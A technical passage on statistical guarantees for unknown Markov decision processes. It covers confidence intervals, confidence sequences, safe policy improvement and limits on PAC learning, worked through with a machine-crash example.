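For very small errors, the identity becomes a derivative. The effect of a small change in one transition probability is the expected number of visits to its state times the difference in danger between the states that gain and lose probability. At the original values for fast, the unsafe probability changes by 0.49 per unit of the fault probability, 0.20 per unit of the crash probability and −0.10 per unit of the probability of finishing. (In Work, the difference comes out of the probability of staying there.)

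These numbers are useful for setting priorities, but not as a guarantee, because they can underestimate the rise. Multiplying each by the full change to the worst value predicts a rise of 0.0108, almost a third less than the actual rise of 0.0157.

Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, show why the largest derivative can also be a poor guide to where to collect data. Their example is a vehicle that crosses five types of terrain to deliver a package and may slip on each. Here V is the expected travel time instead of an unsafe probability. The estimated slipping probabilities give 25.51 steps, while the true ones give 21.62. Three of the terrains show the problem:

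| Terrain | Samples | Change in travel time per unit of slipping probability | Change in upper bound per extra sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |

Travel time is most sensitive to slipping on terrain 4, but the 60 samples from that terrain already make the estimate of its slip probability fairly reliable. One more sample from terrain 1 lowers the upper bound about 40 times as much as one more from terrain 4. Terrain 3 doesn't matter because the vehicle's route never crosses it.

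Badings and colleagues obtain the last column by treating the sample sizes, which determine the interval widths, as parameters and differentiating the worst-case value with respect to them. The derivative does not exist where the effect of a small change depends on its direction. Suppose the engineer's upper bound for staying in Work were exactly 0.89. Lowering it would change the worst-case distribution, but raising it would change nothing, because the bounds on Done and Fault already limit the probability of staying in Work to 0.89. The method detects such cases from the solution of the worst-case problem. It also assumes that no transition disappears.

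Finding the parameter with the largest derivative adds little computation. For a grid model with 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, calculating the worst-case value took 340 seconds, and finding that parameter took another 3.5 seconds. The worst-case calculation is the bottleneck, and the program did not finish it within an hour for a grid with 80,000 states.

Badings and colleagues then used the derivatives to guide learning on a grid with 100 types of terrain and on a drone model with 1,053 parameters. They started with 100 samples per parameter and repeatedly chose one parameter to sample further. Choosing by derivative brought the upper bound down to the true value faster than sampling uniformly, choosing the widest interval, or multiplying interval width by expected visits. The last rule resembles the visit-weighted identity but leaves out how much the next states differ. The tests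 assumed that the learner could sample any parameter at will. Each interval had 90% confidence on its own, so the bounds did not have 90% confidence for the whole model.

Suppose the machine's intervals for fast running are estimated from 800 steps and its interval for the crash probability from 450 faults, most of them recorded over years of cautious running. If the width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, one more fast step lowers the worst-case bound of 0.0256 by about 9 millionths, and one more fault lowers it by about 8 millionths. The machine faults only about once in 50 fast steps, so recording more fast steps is the easier way to lower the bound unless the engineer can provoke faults on a test bench.

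## Confidence sets from a fixed body of data

An analyst who calculates intervals like the machine's from records needs a rule that makes the intervals wide enough to contain all the true probabilities simultaneously, with a stated confidence. The rules below apply when the analyst collects the records first and then calculates the intervals once.

### From counts to an interval MDP

Suppose the engineer has records of 10,000 fast steps, of which 1,000 ended in Done, 200 in Fault and 8,800 in Work. Of the 200 faults, 10 led to a crash. Schnitzer and colleagues treat each transition as a binomial experiment. Each visit to the transition's starting state is a trial, which succeeds if the system makes that transition. Given n trials and k successes, a standard formula gives an interval that misses the true probability with a chance of at most α.

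The machine has five uncertain transitions when it runs fast, so there are five intervals that could miss the true probability. By the union bound, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the five individual chances. Giving each interval α = 0.01 therefore keeps the total within δ = 0.05. The bound holds even if the misses are related, as they are here, because the intervals for Done, Fault and Work all come from the same 10,000 steps.

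With m intervals, the chance of at least one miss is at most m × δ/m = δ. If no interval misses, the true model M is in the uncertainty set of the interval MDP, and the worst case λ(π) over that set bounds the unsafe probability of any policy π, as the first section explained. In the notation used there,

Pr over D [ V(s₀) under π in M ≤ λ(π) for every π ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Because "for every π" is inside the brackets, the engineer can compare a million policies on the same records without widening any interval. If the engineer tested each policy in separate runs, they would have to divide δ among the tests.

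### Four ways to calculate the set

Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval p̂ ± √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), where p̂ = k/n is the observed frequency. It applies to averages of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, so it does not use the fact that a count of successes varies less when successes are rare.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the success probability at which the chance of k or fewer successes is exactly α/2, and its lower end is the success probability at which the chance of k or more successes is exactly α/2.

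Empirical Bernstein bounds estimate the variance v from the data. A common version has the half-width

√(2v ln(4/α)/n) + 7 ln(4/α)/(3(n − 1)).

The first term is small for rare transitions. The second pays for not knowing the variance and dominates when n is small.

Weissman's bound gives an L1 confidence set for a whole next-state distribution. With j possible next states, the set contains every distribution whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most √(2 ln((2ʲ − 2)/α)/n), where α is now the share of the error probability allotted to the whole distribution.

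For the engineer's records, with δ = 0.05 in every case, the results are:

| Method | Lowest Done | Highest Fault | Highest Crash | λ for fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.084 | 0.036 | 0.165 | 0.067 |
| L1 (Weissman) | 0.084 | 0.036 | 0.157 | 0.064 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.088 | 0.026 | 0.174 | 0.049 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.092 | 0.024 | 0.104 | 0.026 |

From the same records at the same confidence, the Hoeffding bound is almost seven times the true value of 0.0099, while the Clopper-Pearson bound is less than three times the true value. Empirical Bernstein gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding on the 10,000 steps in Work but a looser one on the 200 faults. This agrees with *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024), which reports that such bounds are tighter only for probabilities away from 1/2 and, in practice, only with many samples.

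The L1 set for Work is the same as the set given by the Hoeffding intervals, because with three next states the sum of the absolute differences is always twice the largest one. With ten next states and the same error share per transition, the L1 set lets a single probability deviate by up to 1.32 Hoeffding half-widths. That is also the most probability nature can move in total, whereas the intervals let it move up to five half-widths. The intervals are therefore better when most of the danger comes from one rare next state, and the L1 set can be better when the danger is spread over many.

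Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend either Clopper-Pearson or the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, a refined normal approximation. They state that both always reach the required confidence, but a small calculation contradicts this for the Wilson interval. With 1,000 trials, one success and α = 0.01, the interval starts just above 0.0000328. If the true probability is 0.000032, at least one success occurs in 3.1% of cases, and the interval then excludes the true value. This is about three times the allowed error rate of 1%. In these cases the lower bound is too high, which is dangerous if the transition ends a job safely. Clopper-Pearson does not have this problem, and in the paper's tests it needed almost the same number of samples as the Wilson interval.

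### How many visits a given precision takes

Solving Hoeffding's formula for n shows how many visits guarantee a half-width c, whatever the true probability:

n = ln(2/α)/(2c²).

For c = 0.02 and α = 0.01, this is 6,623 visits to each state. Halving the half-width takes four times as many visits. Adding transitions increases the number much less, because α appears only inside the logarithm. Schnitzer and colleagues divide δ among all combinations of state, action and next state. The machine has 32 of these, and dividing δ by 32 instead of five would raise the number of visits to 8,944. Even with a million transitions, it would take only 21,881 visits per state and action.

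The main difficulty is reaching rare states. One fast step in 50 leads to Fault, so 6,623 visits to Fault take about 331,000 visits to Work. About 331 of those faults would end in a crash. Unless a test bench can reproduce faults harmlessly, the engineer would have to wreck hundreds of machines to learn the crash probability to within 0.02.

A normal approximation suggests that far fewer visits are needed. For a probability of 0.02, it gives a half-width of 0.02 after about 325 visits, but it does not guarantee the permitted error rate of 1%. If the true fault probability is 0.02, there is a 4.2% chance that 325 visits include at most two faults, and the usual normal interval then lies entirely below the true value.

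The Clopper-Pearson interval keeps the guarantee and is still narrower when the observed frequency is low. If 12 of 600 steps end in a fault, the observed frequency is 0.02 and the interval's upper end is 0.04. The engineer cannot know the width in advance, because it depends on the records. The interval is widest when half the trials succeed, so a plan that must work for any outcome has to assume that case.

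### Transitions that the records do not show

All these calculations assume that the analyst knows which transitions are possible. Kueffner and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. In the white-box setting, the analyst knows the transition probabilities. In the grey-box setting, the analyst knows only the support, which is the set of possible transitions. In the black-box setting, the analyst doesn't know the support either, but may assume that every possible transition has probability at least p_min.

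With p_min, the analyst can rule out a next state that never appears. If the transition existed, the chance of not seeing it in n visits would be at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. For p_min = 0.001, this bound falls to 0.01 after 4,603 visits. To rule out several next states, the analyst has to divide the allowed error probability among them, so ruling out ten with a total error of 0.01 takes 6,905 visits.

Meggendorfer and colleagues describe another test that adds up the lower bounds for the next states already seen. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another next state. (The paper prints the threshold as p_min, but the correct threshold is 1 − p_min.) This test works well if an action always leads to the same state. For the action fast, which has three next states, the lower bounds would have to be within a total of 0.001 of the observed frequencies. That takes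 nearly four million steps, so counting the visits in which a transition is not seen is the better test here.

The number p_min is an assumption about the machine that an engineer cannot confirm from the records. Suppose the machine can also crash directly from Work, with probability 0.0005 per step. There is a 10% chance that 4,603 recorded steps include no such crash, and an engineer who assumes p_min = 0.001 would then declare it impossible. The true unsafe probability of fast would be 0.0148 instead of 0.0099. To account for events as rare as one in a million, p_min must be no larger than one in a million, and ruling out a single transition then takes at least 4.6 million visits.

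Schnitzer and colleagues mention that, when the support is known, a common shortcut is to replace a lower bound of 0 with a sufficiently small positive number. This preserves the graph but requires another assumption of the same kind, that the number does not exceed the true probability.

Without knowing the support or p_min, we cannot in general use finite data to justify a guarantee over an unlimited time. The standby machine from the previous section eventually crashes, however small its crash probability per step. If that probability is one in a billion, a million steps contain no crash with probability 99.9%, so the records almost always look like those of a harmless machine that never crashes. Any procedure that gives the harmless machine an upper bound below 1 on the probability of ever crashing will nearly always give the standby machine the same bound, although its true probability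 is 1. The remaining difference between the records vanishes as the crash probability per step approaches zero, so a procedure that is valid for every machine can give the harmless one a bound below 1 in at most a fraction δ of cases. Kueffner and colleagues make the same point with a coin that has shown only tails. The chance of ever getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 otherwise, and we cannot tell which from any finite number of tails.

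The working machine is less exposed to unseen transitions because it soon finishes its job. If the engineer adds a direct crash from Work as a sixth uncertain transition, seeing no such crash in 10,000 steps limits its probability to about 0.00055, and the Clopper-Pearson bound rises from 0.026 to about 0.032. The engineer can allow for this transition without p_min, but only if they think to include it.

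### Fewer estimates from the same records

Meggendorfer and colleagues also tighten the bounds by reducing the number of probabilities to estimate. In Fault, the machine either crashes or returns to Work, so an interval for one probability also determines the interval for the other. The analyst can therefore divide δ by four instead of five, which reduces the Hoeffding requirement from 6,623 visits to 6,344. Errors in separately sampled distributions are independent, so the analyst can also multiply their confidence levels instead of adding their error probabilities, but this reduced the number of samples by only about 1%.

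Larger savings come from the structure of the model. All states in an end component have the same highest probability of reaching a target, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate the transitions inside it. An analyst can also treat a group of states as a single step and estimate only where a run leaves the group. Meggendorfer and colleagues tested the methods on nine types of model, with δ = 0.1. They calculated how many samples would be enough in the worst case to learn every probability to a given precision:

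| Change to the standard method | Average factor by which samples fell | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson instead of Hoeffding | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Merging chains of states | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All general improvements together | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| Also skipping probabilities irrelevant to the question | 91 | 1,579 |

The last row shows that most of the gain comes from asking one question instead of learning the whole model. The average is less informative than it looks because a few models with very large factors dominate it, and some models gained little.

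In a second test, they simulated a fixed number of runs, calculated bounds by the standard method, and looked for the smallest part of the data from which their own method gave bounds at least as tight. Their method needed between half and less than a hundredth of the runs, and less than a tenth for six of the nine questions. But the standard method's bounds were sometimes very loose. In one model of a wireless network, it used 2.5 million runs to produce an interval for a probability that was 0.91 wide, which is too wide to be useful. Their method needed 179,000 runs to match it.

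If the engineer treats the machine's Work and Fault states as one group, each job becomes a single trial that ends in Done or Crash. The records contain 1,010 jobs and 10 crashes, which give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval with an upper limit of 0.018, well below the 0.026 from the separate transitions. However, this bound covers only the policy of always running fast. Every other policy would have to be tried on its own set of jobs, and with many states and actions there are soon too many policies to try. Grouping can also waste data if runs stay in the group for a very long time, because each run yields only one sample however many steps it takes.

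### Improving on a policy that is already in use

An organisation often already accepts the risk of its current policy but wants a better one without experimenting. Safe policy improvement uses data recorded under the current policy, called the baseline, to find a new policy that is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most ζ worse than the baseline.

Choosing the policy with the best worst-case bound does not achieve this. With the intervals from earlier sections, the cautious policy has the better bound but is less safe than the fast policy in some of the models. In the most extreme of these, switching from fast to cautious raises the unsafe probability from 0.0058 to 0.0165.

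*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) avoids this by comparing both policies in the same model. For each candidate, it finds the model in the uncertainty set where the candidate does worst relative to the baseline, then selects the candidate with the highest worst-case difference. The baseline is also a candidate, with a difference of zero, so the selected policy's worst-case difference cannot be negative. If the set contains the true model, the selected policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline. For the machine, this method keeps whichever policy the operator already uses, because fast is safer in some models within the intervals and cautious is safer in others.

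A second method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), changes the baseline only where the records contain enough samples. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, give the number N of samples that the original version by Laroche and colleagues needs for each state and action:

N = 32 V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ).

Here V is the largest possible discounted reward, γ is the discount factor, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The term 2^|S| comes from Weissman's bound, because an action might lead to any state. This term makes N grow in proportion to the number of states.

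Wienhöft and colleagues remove this term by splitting each step into yes-or-no questions. After a fast step, the first question is whether the job is done, which has probability 0.10. If not, the second is whether the machine has faulted, which has probability 0.02/0.90, or about 0.022. Multiplying the probabilities of the answers recovers the original transition probabilities, so the value of every policy is unchanged. Each question has only two outcomes, and the logarithm becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ), which grows very slowly with the number of states. The split is needed only in the proof.

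For 100 states, four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the formulas require about 100 million samples per state-action pair for the original method and 21 million for the new one. Wienhöft and colleagues also derive a tighter version from a uniform prior, which makes its guarantee Bayesian, but they concede that 100 states still require over 10 million samples per state-action pair. Practitioners therefore set N by hand. With N = 100 in this example, the formula only bounds the loss at about 46, minus any improvement that the estimated model predicts, although no policy can lose more than 2.

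SPIBB may still be useful in practice. Wienhöft and colleagues tested it on three environments with 25 to 376 states, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. Policies optimised directly on the observed frequencies fell well below the baseline in the worst runs for several data set sizes, while the SPIBB policies were more reliable. In one grid environment, the tightest version began to improve on the baseline with about half the data the original needed. These results are evidence that the method works on such problems, although the guarantee was too weak to establish this.

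### Records that are not independent

The binomial calculation requires independent trials. In a Markov model, the outcomes of the first n visits to a state are independent if the analyst fixes n in advance, even when several visits come from the same run. The resulting bound can be invalid if the number of visits used depends on their outcomes, for instance when an engineer keeps collecting data until the bound looks good enough.

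Duplicate records can make a confidence interval miss the true probability far more often than its stated level implies. Suppose ten sensors each log every fault, so that 45 faults appear as 450 records. If the true crash probability is 0.05, there is a one-in-three chance that at most one of the 45 faults ends in a crash. In that case, a 99% Clopper-Pearson interval that treats the records as 450 separate faults lies entirely below 0.05.

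A state that omits relevant history causes a different problem. Suppose 3% of faults end in a crash if the machine was running cautiously, but 7% do if it was running fast. The model has only one Fault state, and nearly all the recorded faults occurred during cautious running, so the estimated crash probability is close to 0.03. This does no harm for the cautious policy, because the computed unsafe probability is the number of crashes divided by the number of jobs, which is right whatever the state omits.

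The error appears when the engineer uses the model to judge another policy. The model estimates an unsafe probability of 0.0060 for fast and 0.0071 for cautious, so fast looks safer. But the true probability for fast is 0.0138, so switching to it nearly doubles the risk. More records of cautious running narrow the interval around the wrong estimate without correcting it.

Conditions can also change after the engineer has collected the data. In *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Suilen (2025) leaves PAC methods out of his experiments with changing environments because their guarantees "lose all meaning" there. He suggests that modeling how fast and in what direction the environment changes might restore some form of guarantee.

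To handle missing history, Suilen extends SPIBB to environments where the last few observations contain everything relevant, and treats each sequence of those observations as a state. For the machine, recording the last action is enough. Fault then becomes two states, and the one reached after running fast has almost no records of its own. If it had none, its crash probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the worst-case unsafe probability of fast would be 0.17, even if the engineer knew the probabilities in Work exactly.

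## Guarantees while data are still being collected

If a bound is too loose, an engineer can often collect more data and calculate it again. The stated confidence of the intervals in the previous section then no longer holds, because it assumes that the number of observations was fixed in advance. A method that keeps sampling until the answer is precise enough needs intervals that remain valid however often they are recalculated.

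### The sampling loop

Most methods that learn an unknown MDP by interacting with it assume the learner can start a run in the initial state, choose an action at each step, observe the next state and restart at any time. They repeat the sample, infer and solve steps from the first section, but now robust value iteration gives both a lower and an upper bound on the lowest unsafe probability any policy can achieve. The lower bound uses the transition probabilities in the uncertainty set that are most favorable to the operator, and the upper bound uses the least favorable. The methods keep adding samples and recalculating until the two bounds are within ε of each other.

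With the machine's intervals from earlier sections, the lower bound is 0.0025, from fast running in the most favourable model, and the upper bound is 0.0165, from cautious running in the least favourable one. The gap is 0.014, so sampling continues if ε is 0.01. Once the gap is below ε, the policy with the best worst case is at most ε worse than the safest policy, if the intervals contain the true model.

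*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) made the loop practical for MDPs. An earlier algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues (2014) had the same kind of guarantee, but it needed so many samples before changing any bound that its first update for a consensus protocol with 272 states would have taken about 10³³⁸ steps.

Ashok and colleagues update the bounds from the start. Suppose an action has led to the target once and to a dead end four times. With an allowed error of 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.48, so the probability of the dead end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32. The remaining 0.68 might all lead to the target, so 0.68 is already an upper bound on the probability of reaching it. The true value in their example is 0.5.

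The tests covered 16 combinations of model and property, with 30 minutes for each. When the program was given the number of possible next states for each action, the gap between the bounds fell below 0.1 in all 16 cases and below 0.01 in 15. When it was given only p_min, the lower limit on positive transition probabilities, the gap fell below 0.1 in six cases and stayed at 1 in five. Bounds with a gap of 1 are correct but uninformative. The method can stop at any time and report its current bounds, but these may be imprecise.

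### Repeated looks at the data

Suppose a buyer accepts a machine if a test shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of its faults end in a crash. For one particular machine, the true probability is exactly 0.10, so any approval is an error. The engineer calculates a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit after 29 faults. If the limit is not below 0.10, the engineer collects more faults and calculates again after 46 and after 61:

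| Faults | Most crashes allowed | Chance of first approval at this look | Chance of approval so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 1.8% | 9.0% |

Each test has an error rate below 5%, but the three together approve the machine in 9% of cases. An engineer who can continue indefinitely is certain to approve it eventually. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability p. As the number of trials n grows, the deviation repeatedly reaches about √(2p(1 − p) ln ln n / n) in both directions. A 95% confidence limit allows for a deviation of only about 1.64 √(p(1 − p)/n). Because ln ln n grows without bound, though very slowly, the deviation eventually exceeds what the limit allows.

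Kueffner and colleagues argue that most published versions of the sampling loop make the mistake of giving every round the full error probability δ and then treating the last interval as if it were the only one. The correctness proofs for these versions assume that an error is no more likely when the loop stops than at any other time, which is not true in general when the stopping time depends on the data.

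The example has four states. In the first, action a leads to a second state with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. In the second, action b always leads to the target, so the probability of reaching the target is p. Suppose the learner keeps restarting before it tries b. (The printed example labels the two sample counts inconsistently, but the argument works if a is the action with the growing count.) The interval for b then remains 0 to 1, and the interval for the value runs from 0 to U, where U is the upper limit for a. If the required precision ε equals p, the loop stops only when U is below p, so the reported interval always excludes the true value. By the law of the iterated logarithm, U eventually falls below p with probability 1.

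The example is contrived, since a sensible learner would try b, and ε would rarely equal p. It refutes the general argument but does not show how often real programs fail. With p = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and Hoeffding intervals, the deviations in the law of the iterated logarithm reach the margin only after about e⁸⁰ samples, a 35-digit number. The same calculation gives about 230,000 samples for Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are narrower. This fits the report by Kueffner and colleagues, who could not find a Hoeffding implementation that fails reliably but cite Frey (2010), which shows that stopping at a chosen width with Clopper-Pearson intervals breaks the guarantee for some parameters.

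They say the error invalidates the correctness proofs of six works:

- Weininger and colleagues (2021) on games that track information flow
- Agarwal and colleagues (2022) on long-run average rewards
- Suilen and colleagues (2022) on anytime learning of robust policies
- Baier and colleagues (2023) on limited access to samples
- Badings and colleagues (2023) on control with non-Gaussian noise
- Perez and colleagues' algorithm for LTL objectives

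Weininger and Wienhöft, who each co-wrote one of these works, are also among the critics. A result with an invalid proof may still be true, but until someone repairs the proof, the stated confidence is unsupported if the data determine when sampling stops. Kueffner and colleagues exempt only one of the works with this loop that they survey. In it, Ashok and colleagues allow an error probability of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and so on, for a total of δ. But their published program had a bug and did not divide the error probability properly.

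### Dividing the error probability among the looks

The same repair works for any sequence of sample sizes fixed in advance. The analyst gives each look a share of δ, with the shares adding up to at most δ. By the union bound, all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The analyst may also intersect each interval with the earlier ones, so the intervals never have to widen.

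How the shares shrink makes a large difference. Suppose an analyst looks after every 100 samples, uses Hoeffding intervals and allows a total error of 0.05. After 100,000 samples, the margins are:

| Division of the error probability | Margin |
|---|---|
| All of it for a single planned look | 0.0043 |
| Shares proportional to 1/i² for look number i | 0.0095 |
| Half the previous share at each look | 0.059 |

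With halving, the margin never falls below 0.0589, even with unlimited samples, because halving the share eventually widens the margin about as much as the new samples narrow it. Kueffner and colleagues prove that the margin has a positive lower limit for all the usual intervals when the looks are evenly spaced and the shares shrink exponentially. Halving works if the sample size doubles between looks, since about ten looks then cover 100,000 samples, and the margin is about 0.007. In their experiments, Ashok and colleagues combined halving with a constant 10,000 runs per round. For a state that each run visits once, the margin could then never fall below about 0.006. Their proof that the loop reaches any desired precision uses a different schedule, which they describe as infeasibly long.

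Looking at the data less often uses less of the error probability but delays when the analyst can stop. The union bound is also looser than it needs to be, because it counts each look as a separate chance to be wrong, even though the data after 10,100 samples are nearly the same as after 10,000.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence avoids fixed looks altogether. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. If Cₙ is the set after n samples, the requirement is

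Pr [ the true probability is in Cₙ for every n ] ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary confidence interval is correct with probability at least 1 − δ at each sample size n taken separately. With a confidence sequence, the probability that the intervals are correct at every n simultaneously is at least 1 − δ, so the guarantee still holds if the analyst stops at any time and for any reason, including that the result looks good.

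One way to construct such a sequence is to bet against each candidate value q for the crash probability. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the outcome of every fault, at odds that would be fair if q were correct. Before each fault, the gambler uses the data so far to assign a probability u to a crash. A crash multiplies the gambler's money by u/q, and any other outcome multiplies it by (1 − u)/(1 − q). If q is correct, the expected factor is 1, so no betting system makes money on average.

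A nonnegative martingale is a quantity that never becomes negative and whose expected next value equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. This is because if the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ, the average final amount is still at most 1, so at most a fraction δ of gamblers can reach 1/δ. The analyst therefore rejects q once the money exceeds 1/δ. The true value has at most a δ chance of ever being rejected, so the values not yet rejected form a confidence sequence.

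If the gambler's prediction after k crashes in n faults is (k + 1)/(n + 2), a candidate q stays in the set as long as n + 1 times the binomial probability of exactly k crashes is at least δ. With δ = 0.05, ruling out q = 0.10 in the buyer's test now takes 69 faults without a crash instead of 29, but the engineer can check the results after every fault.

A confidence sequence loosens the guarantee less when the data contain some crashes. With 10 crashes in 200 faults, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.024 to 0.090, while the confidence sequence runs from 0.013 to 0.123. If the probabilities in Work are known, using the confidence sequence raises the bound on the unsafe probability of fast running from 0.018 to 0.024. In the long run, the best possible confidence sequences have margins proportional to √((ln ln n + ln(1/δ))/n), compared with √(ln(1/δ)/n) for a single look. The extra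 ln ln n term comes from the law of the iterated logarithm.

### Testing the value directly

At each state and action, robust value iteration needs only a bound on the average of V over the next states, not an interval for each transition. Kueffner and colleagues use this in their value test, where a gambler bets against whole distributions over next states and nature chooses the worst distribution not yet rejected. The analyst no longer has to divide the error probability among the next states, which helps most when there are many of them.

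The remaining distributions form a likelihood set like the one in the section on uncertainty sets, with a cut-off that changes as data arrive. The set has no simple formula, but the distribution in it with the lowest average of V gives each observed next state r a probability proportional to its count divided by η + V(r), which favours next states with low values. Bisection finds the single value of η that puts this distribution on the boundary of the set.

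The usual loop divides δ among rounds and then among state-action pairs. The new method divides δ only among state-action pairs and runs a confidence sequence for each pair. Every sample can then immediately improve the bounds, which guide the choice of the next action. The error probability does not depend on how the learner chooses actions, because that choice only affects when the next sample from a given pair arrives.

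### How many samples this saves

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on reachability questions from two collections of benchmark models, 320 combinations in all. They repeated each experiment ten times and stopped any run that reached 120 seconds. To score a method, they divided its number of samples on each model by that of the best method for that model, then took the geometric mean over all models, so a method that was best on every model would score 1.

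| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Value test, updated after every sample | 1.3 |
| Clopper-Pearson with shares of 1/i², updated after every sample | about 2 |
| Clopper-Pearson with shares of 1/i², in separate rounds | 5.9 |
| Hoeffding with shares of 1/i², in separate rounds | 6.8 |
| Hoeffding with halved shares, in separate rounds | 22 |
| Ashok and colleagues' method, reimplemented | 50 |

According to the paper's abstract, the new implementation needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. The 50 is the 2019 method's score relative to the best method on each model. The value test alone scores 1.3, so the factor relative to it is 50/1.3, or about 38. In these scores, a method that ran out of time on a model counts as needing twice as many samples as the worst method. The value test timed out on one model, and without that model its score would be 1.1.

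Much of the improvement doesn't require confidence sequences. Replacing halved shares with shares of 1/i² and changing the number of runs per round reduces the score from 22 to 6.8. Updating after every sample then reduces it by a factor of almost three, and the value test by a further factor of about 1.6. One confidence sequence, based on Hoeffding's inequality and betting, scored 11, which is worse than the best methods with separate rounds.

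In a separate test on single distributions, the researchers gave each method 100,000 samples and a total confidence of 90%. The value test was always among the best. It was sometimes more precise than Clopper-Pearson intervals computed only once, with the full 10% error probability, because those intervals must hold for every transition separately. These comparisons count samples rather than computing time, which is reasonable for physical systems, where a machine may need minutes to produce each sample.

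### What no learner can promise

Valid bounds may still be too wide to be useful, and no method can bound in advance how long narrowing them will take for every possible system. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove this for LTL, a language for describing properties of whole runs. They call a formula PAC-learnable if an algorithm can find a policy within ε of optimal in any finite MDP with probability 1 − δ, using a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. A formula is PAC-learnable exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "No crash ever" is therefore not PAC-learnable, unlike "no crash within 1,000 steps".

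The proof uses two MDPs that are hard to tell apart. In both, one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other leads to a bad state with probability p, and otherwise the system stays where it is. The MDPs differ only in which action is which. Until the learner has seen the system leave its first state, the data are equally likely in both, and the learner can only guess. To choose correctly with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

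ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The number of states and actions is the same in both cases, so no formula based on those numbers can be large enough for every p. The learner may be able to sample any state at will, and the result still holds.

This does not contradict the guarantees above. Kueffner and colleagues assume that the learner knows which transitions are possible, and this knowledge would immediately distinguish the two MDPs. They also do not limit the number of samples in advance. Their loop runs until the bounds meet, which can take very long when some transitions are very rare. Yang and colleagues list the other ways to obtain a guarantee: limit the number of steps, accept whatever precision the available time allows, assume something about the transition probabilities such as p_min,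 or change the objective.

Changing the objective can change which policy is best. Alur and colleagues, who published a weaker version of the impossibility theorem at about the same time, also showed that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards always preserves optimal or even nearly optimal policies. For example, if a crash of the machine after t steps counts only 0.95ᵗ, the discounted crash probability is 0.0061 for fast running and 0.0055 for cautious running. A learner would therefore choose cautious running, although fast running is less likely to lead to a crash eventually. With a discount factor of 0.99 it would choose fast running, but nobody can know how close to 1 the factor must be without knowing the transition probabilities.

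### Optimal policies in the limit

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) shows that the learner eventually finds an optimal policy, but does not guarantee a good policy after a known number of samples. The result assumes finite, known sets of states and actions and a simulator that can restart, but does not require knowing p_min.

Their algorithm guesses p_min instead. In stage k, it sets the guess, the permitted error in the value and the permitted error probability all to 1/2ᵏ, simulates enough runs for these settings and outputs a policy. Once the guess is no larger than the true p_min, each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best value and the second-best. When 1/2ᵏ falls below this gap, a policy whose value is within 1/2ᵏ of the best must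 be optimal. The error probabilities of all stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

For the machine, minimising the crash probability is the same as maximising the probability of reaching Done. The smallest positive transition probability is 0.012, and the guess falls below it in stage 7. The gap between always fast and always cautious is 0.00196, just above 1/2⁹. With probability at least 99.6%, the algorithm outputs the fast policy in every stage from stage 9 on. However, an engineer who doesn't know the transition probabilities doesn't know that this holds from stage 9, and so can never stop and claim a bound. The result therefore explains why learning works in the long run, but it cannot by itself support a safety guarantee.

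### Certifying that something will eventually happen

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies whether an already fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1, for example whether every job eventually ends. It considers finite MDPs and deterministic memoryless policies, with samples as the only source of information. The certificate is a ranking supermartingale, which assigns each state a nonnegative number that falls by at least a fixed amount on average in every step outside the target. Because the number can't go below zero, the run reaches the target with probability 1.

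The expected number of steps to the target is such a certificate. When the machine runs fast, a job takes 10.1 more steps on average from Work and 10.6 from Fault. From either state, this expected number falls by exactly 1 per step on average. The certificate remains valid under moderate errors in the model, since the same two values give an average decrease of at least 0.79 for all transition probabilities within the engineer's intervals.

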